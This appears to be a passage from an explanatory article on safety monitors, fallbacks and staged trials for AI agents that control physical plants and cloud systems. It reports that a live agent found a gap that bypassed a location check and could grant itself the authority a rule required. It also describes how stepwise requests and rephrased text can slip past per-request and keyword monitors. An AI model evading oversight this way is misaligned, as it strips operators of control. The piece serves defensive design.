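- Nobody may delete the last copy of a record without permission.
- An aircraft with a protective medical marking may not carry non-medical cargo across the front line.

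The last rule shows why the monitor must remember earlier requests. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the line, amends the cargo list to include ammunition, and then orders the crossing. Each request looks acceptable by itself. The monitor can refuse the crossing only by combining the earlier marking, the aircraft's position and the text of the cargo list.

The system tries each request on a simulated copy of the world, checks the rules, and carries out the real action only if the request passes. Tether does something similar with files.

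| Test | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on the evacuation agent | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Scripted planner: missions that broke a rule | 77% of 400 | 0% of 400 |
| Scripted planner: casualty records delivered | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B with planted instructions: missions that broke a rule | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

A simpler control that checked each request in isolation missed six of the nine attacks and blocked a third of the legitimate runs. This supports using rules that account for earlier steps.

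The scripted planner knew none of the rules, but after a refusal it could try another facility or ask for permission. It still delivered the record in about four out of five missions with a refusal. In the other 60, it gave up because it could reach no permitted facility. The checks correctly stopped it from breaking a rule, but the record went undelivered. In the tank, a safe controller takes over, whereas here a person would have to. The system also cannot enforce a rule such as "the casualty must reach a surgeon", as the theory of enforceable policies would predict.

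The zeros in these results are weaker evidence than they appear. Kekatos and colleagues designed the attacks around their own rules, and only 12 missions used a language model, so the true failure rate with one could be as high as about 24 percent. The free-text check looks for words on a fixed list, which an attacker could avoid by rephrasing.

The flaws the researchers found in their own system are more useful to an operator. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check, and a live agent came across one of these gaps by itself. The agent could also grant itself the authority that a rule required. The researchers added a test for every tool that can place a record, and the system now accepts approvals only from someone other than the agent. A plant would have the same kind of gap if its monitor covered the control screen but the agent could also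 reach the valve through a maintenance laptop.

### Cloud actions without a safe state

The tank is easy to protect because one number shows the danger, the number can change only so fast, and engineers know what to do when it gets too high. Some cloud services have similar measurements. If the checkout agent changes the memory limit and errors increase, a simple program can restore the old limit. But deleting a database has no equivalent of the tank's 9 m level, and PocketOS lost its live database to a single request.

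*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that agents suggest to cloud systems, and contrasts it with physical safety monitors, which usually enforce exact limits on a system's state. The gate can enforce the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic.

An operator can instead sort actions by how much of the damage someone could undo.

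| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Resize a service | Restore the old size | Sales lost in the meantime |
| Deploy faulty code | Return to the previous version | Wrong entries in the database |
| Delete a database | Restore a backup | Changes since that backup are lost |
| Publish a malicious package | Withdraw it | Copies that people have installed |
| Leak a password | Replace it | Anything a thief has already done |
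| Leak medical records | Not possible | The leak itself |

Backups, delayed deletion and staged rollout are the nearest equivalents to the tank's safe controller. A backup helps only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the backup and staff have practised restoring it. Restoring from an hourly backup can still lose up to an hour of orders.

Delaying a deletion gives staff time to respond, which the tank provides naturally. The delay has to be longer than the time staff need to notice the deletion and cancel it. Suppose an agent deletes an internal database at 6 p.m. on Friday, and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. A 48-hour delay would expire on Sunday evening. A 72-hour delay would leave nine hours to respond, but over a long weekend it would expire before staff returned.

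In a staged rollout, a company gives a change to a few customers first. If 100,000 people use a service each hour, and 1 percent of them get the new version for the first hour, a fault reaches about 1,000 people before the company stops it. This works only for faults that show up within the hour, so an error in month-end billing would still reach everyone.

A code host can apply a similar delay by holding each release while it notifies the maintainers. This might have given Cline time to stop the release that installed OpenClaw. Holding releases would also delay urgent security fixes, which is risky now that agents can turn a published fix into an attack.

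None of these methods can undo a leak. If the new version displays other customers' medical records, releasing that version to only 1 percent of users limits how many people see them, but the records have still leaked. Operators have to prevent such leaks, either by keeping secrets away from the agent or by closing every channel through which it could send them.

### Evidence for letting an agent act

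Even with a good fallback, the agent's own quality matters:

$$\text{overflows per year} = \text{times the agent reaches the limit per year} \times P(\text{fallback fails})$$

If the agent fills the tank to the threshold once a week and the fallback fails once in 1,000 attempts, the operator should expect an overflow about every 19 years. If the agent fills the tank that high only once a year, the expected time between overflows is 1,000 years.

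Engineers can test the fallback directly. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At 10 minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or about three weeks on a test rig, compared with the millions of hours needed to show that a sandbox will contain an agent. The result would apply only to a valve in the same condition as the one on the rig, so the operator would have to keep testing as the real valve wears.

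The agent needs a longer trial. CISA and its partners recommend starting on dedicated test systems, then moving to realistic ones with real hardware, and only then to production. In the first production stage, the agent could receive live data and propose actions while people continue to run the plant. Evaluators would count how many of its proposals would have reached a safety limit. The trial should include broken sensors, late messages and maintenance notes with planted instructions, since months of normal operation may contain none of these.

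If the agent does well, the operator could let it control one slow process during staffed hours, on randomly chosen days. The operator should end the trial if the monitor has to intervene more often on those days than on the others. This comparison requires good records, which many companies may not have. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what actions it had taken, or why.

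The agent should also do the job better than the technology it would replace. The nine agencies advise operators to first consider whether an established tool meets their needs. For the tank, a conventional controller probably does, because keeping water near a set level requires no understanding of language. Language models are more useful for reading hundreds of maintenance requests a night, and the agents in California do that without controlling any equipment.
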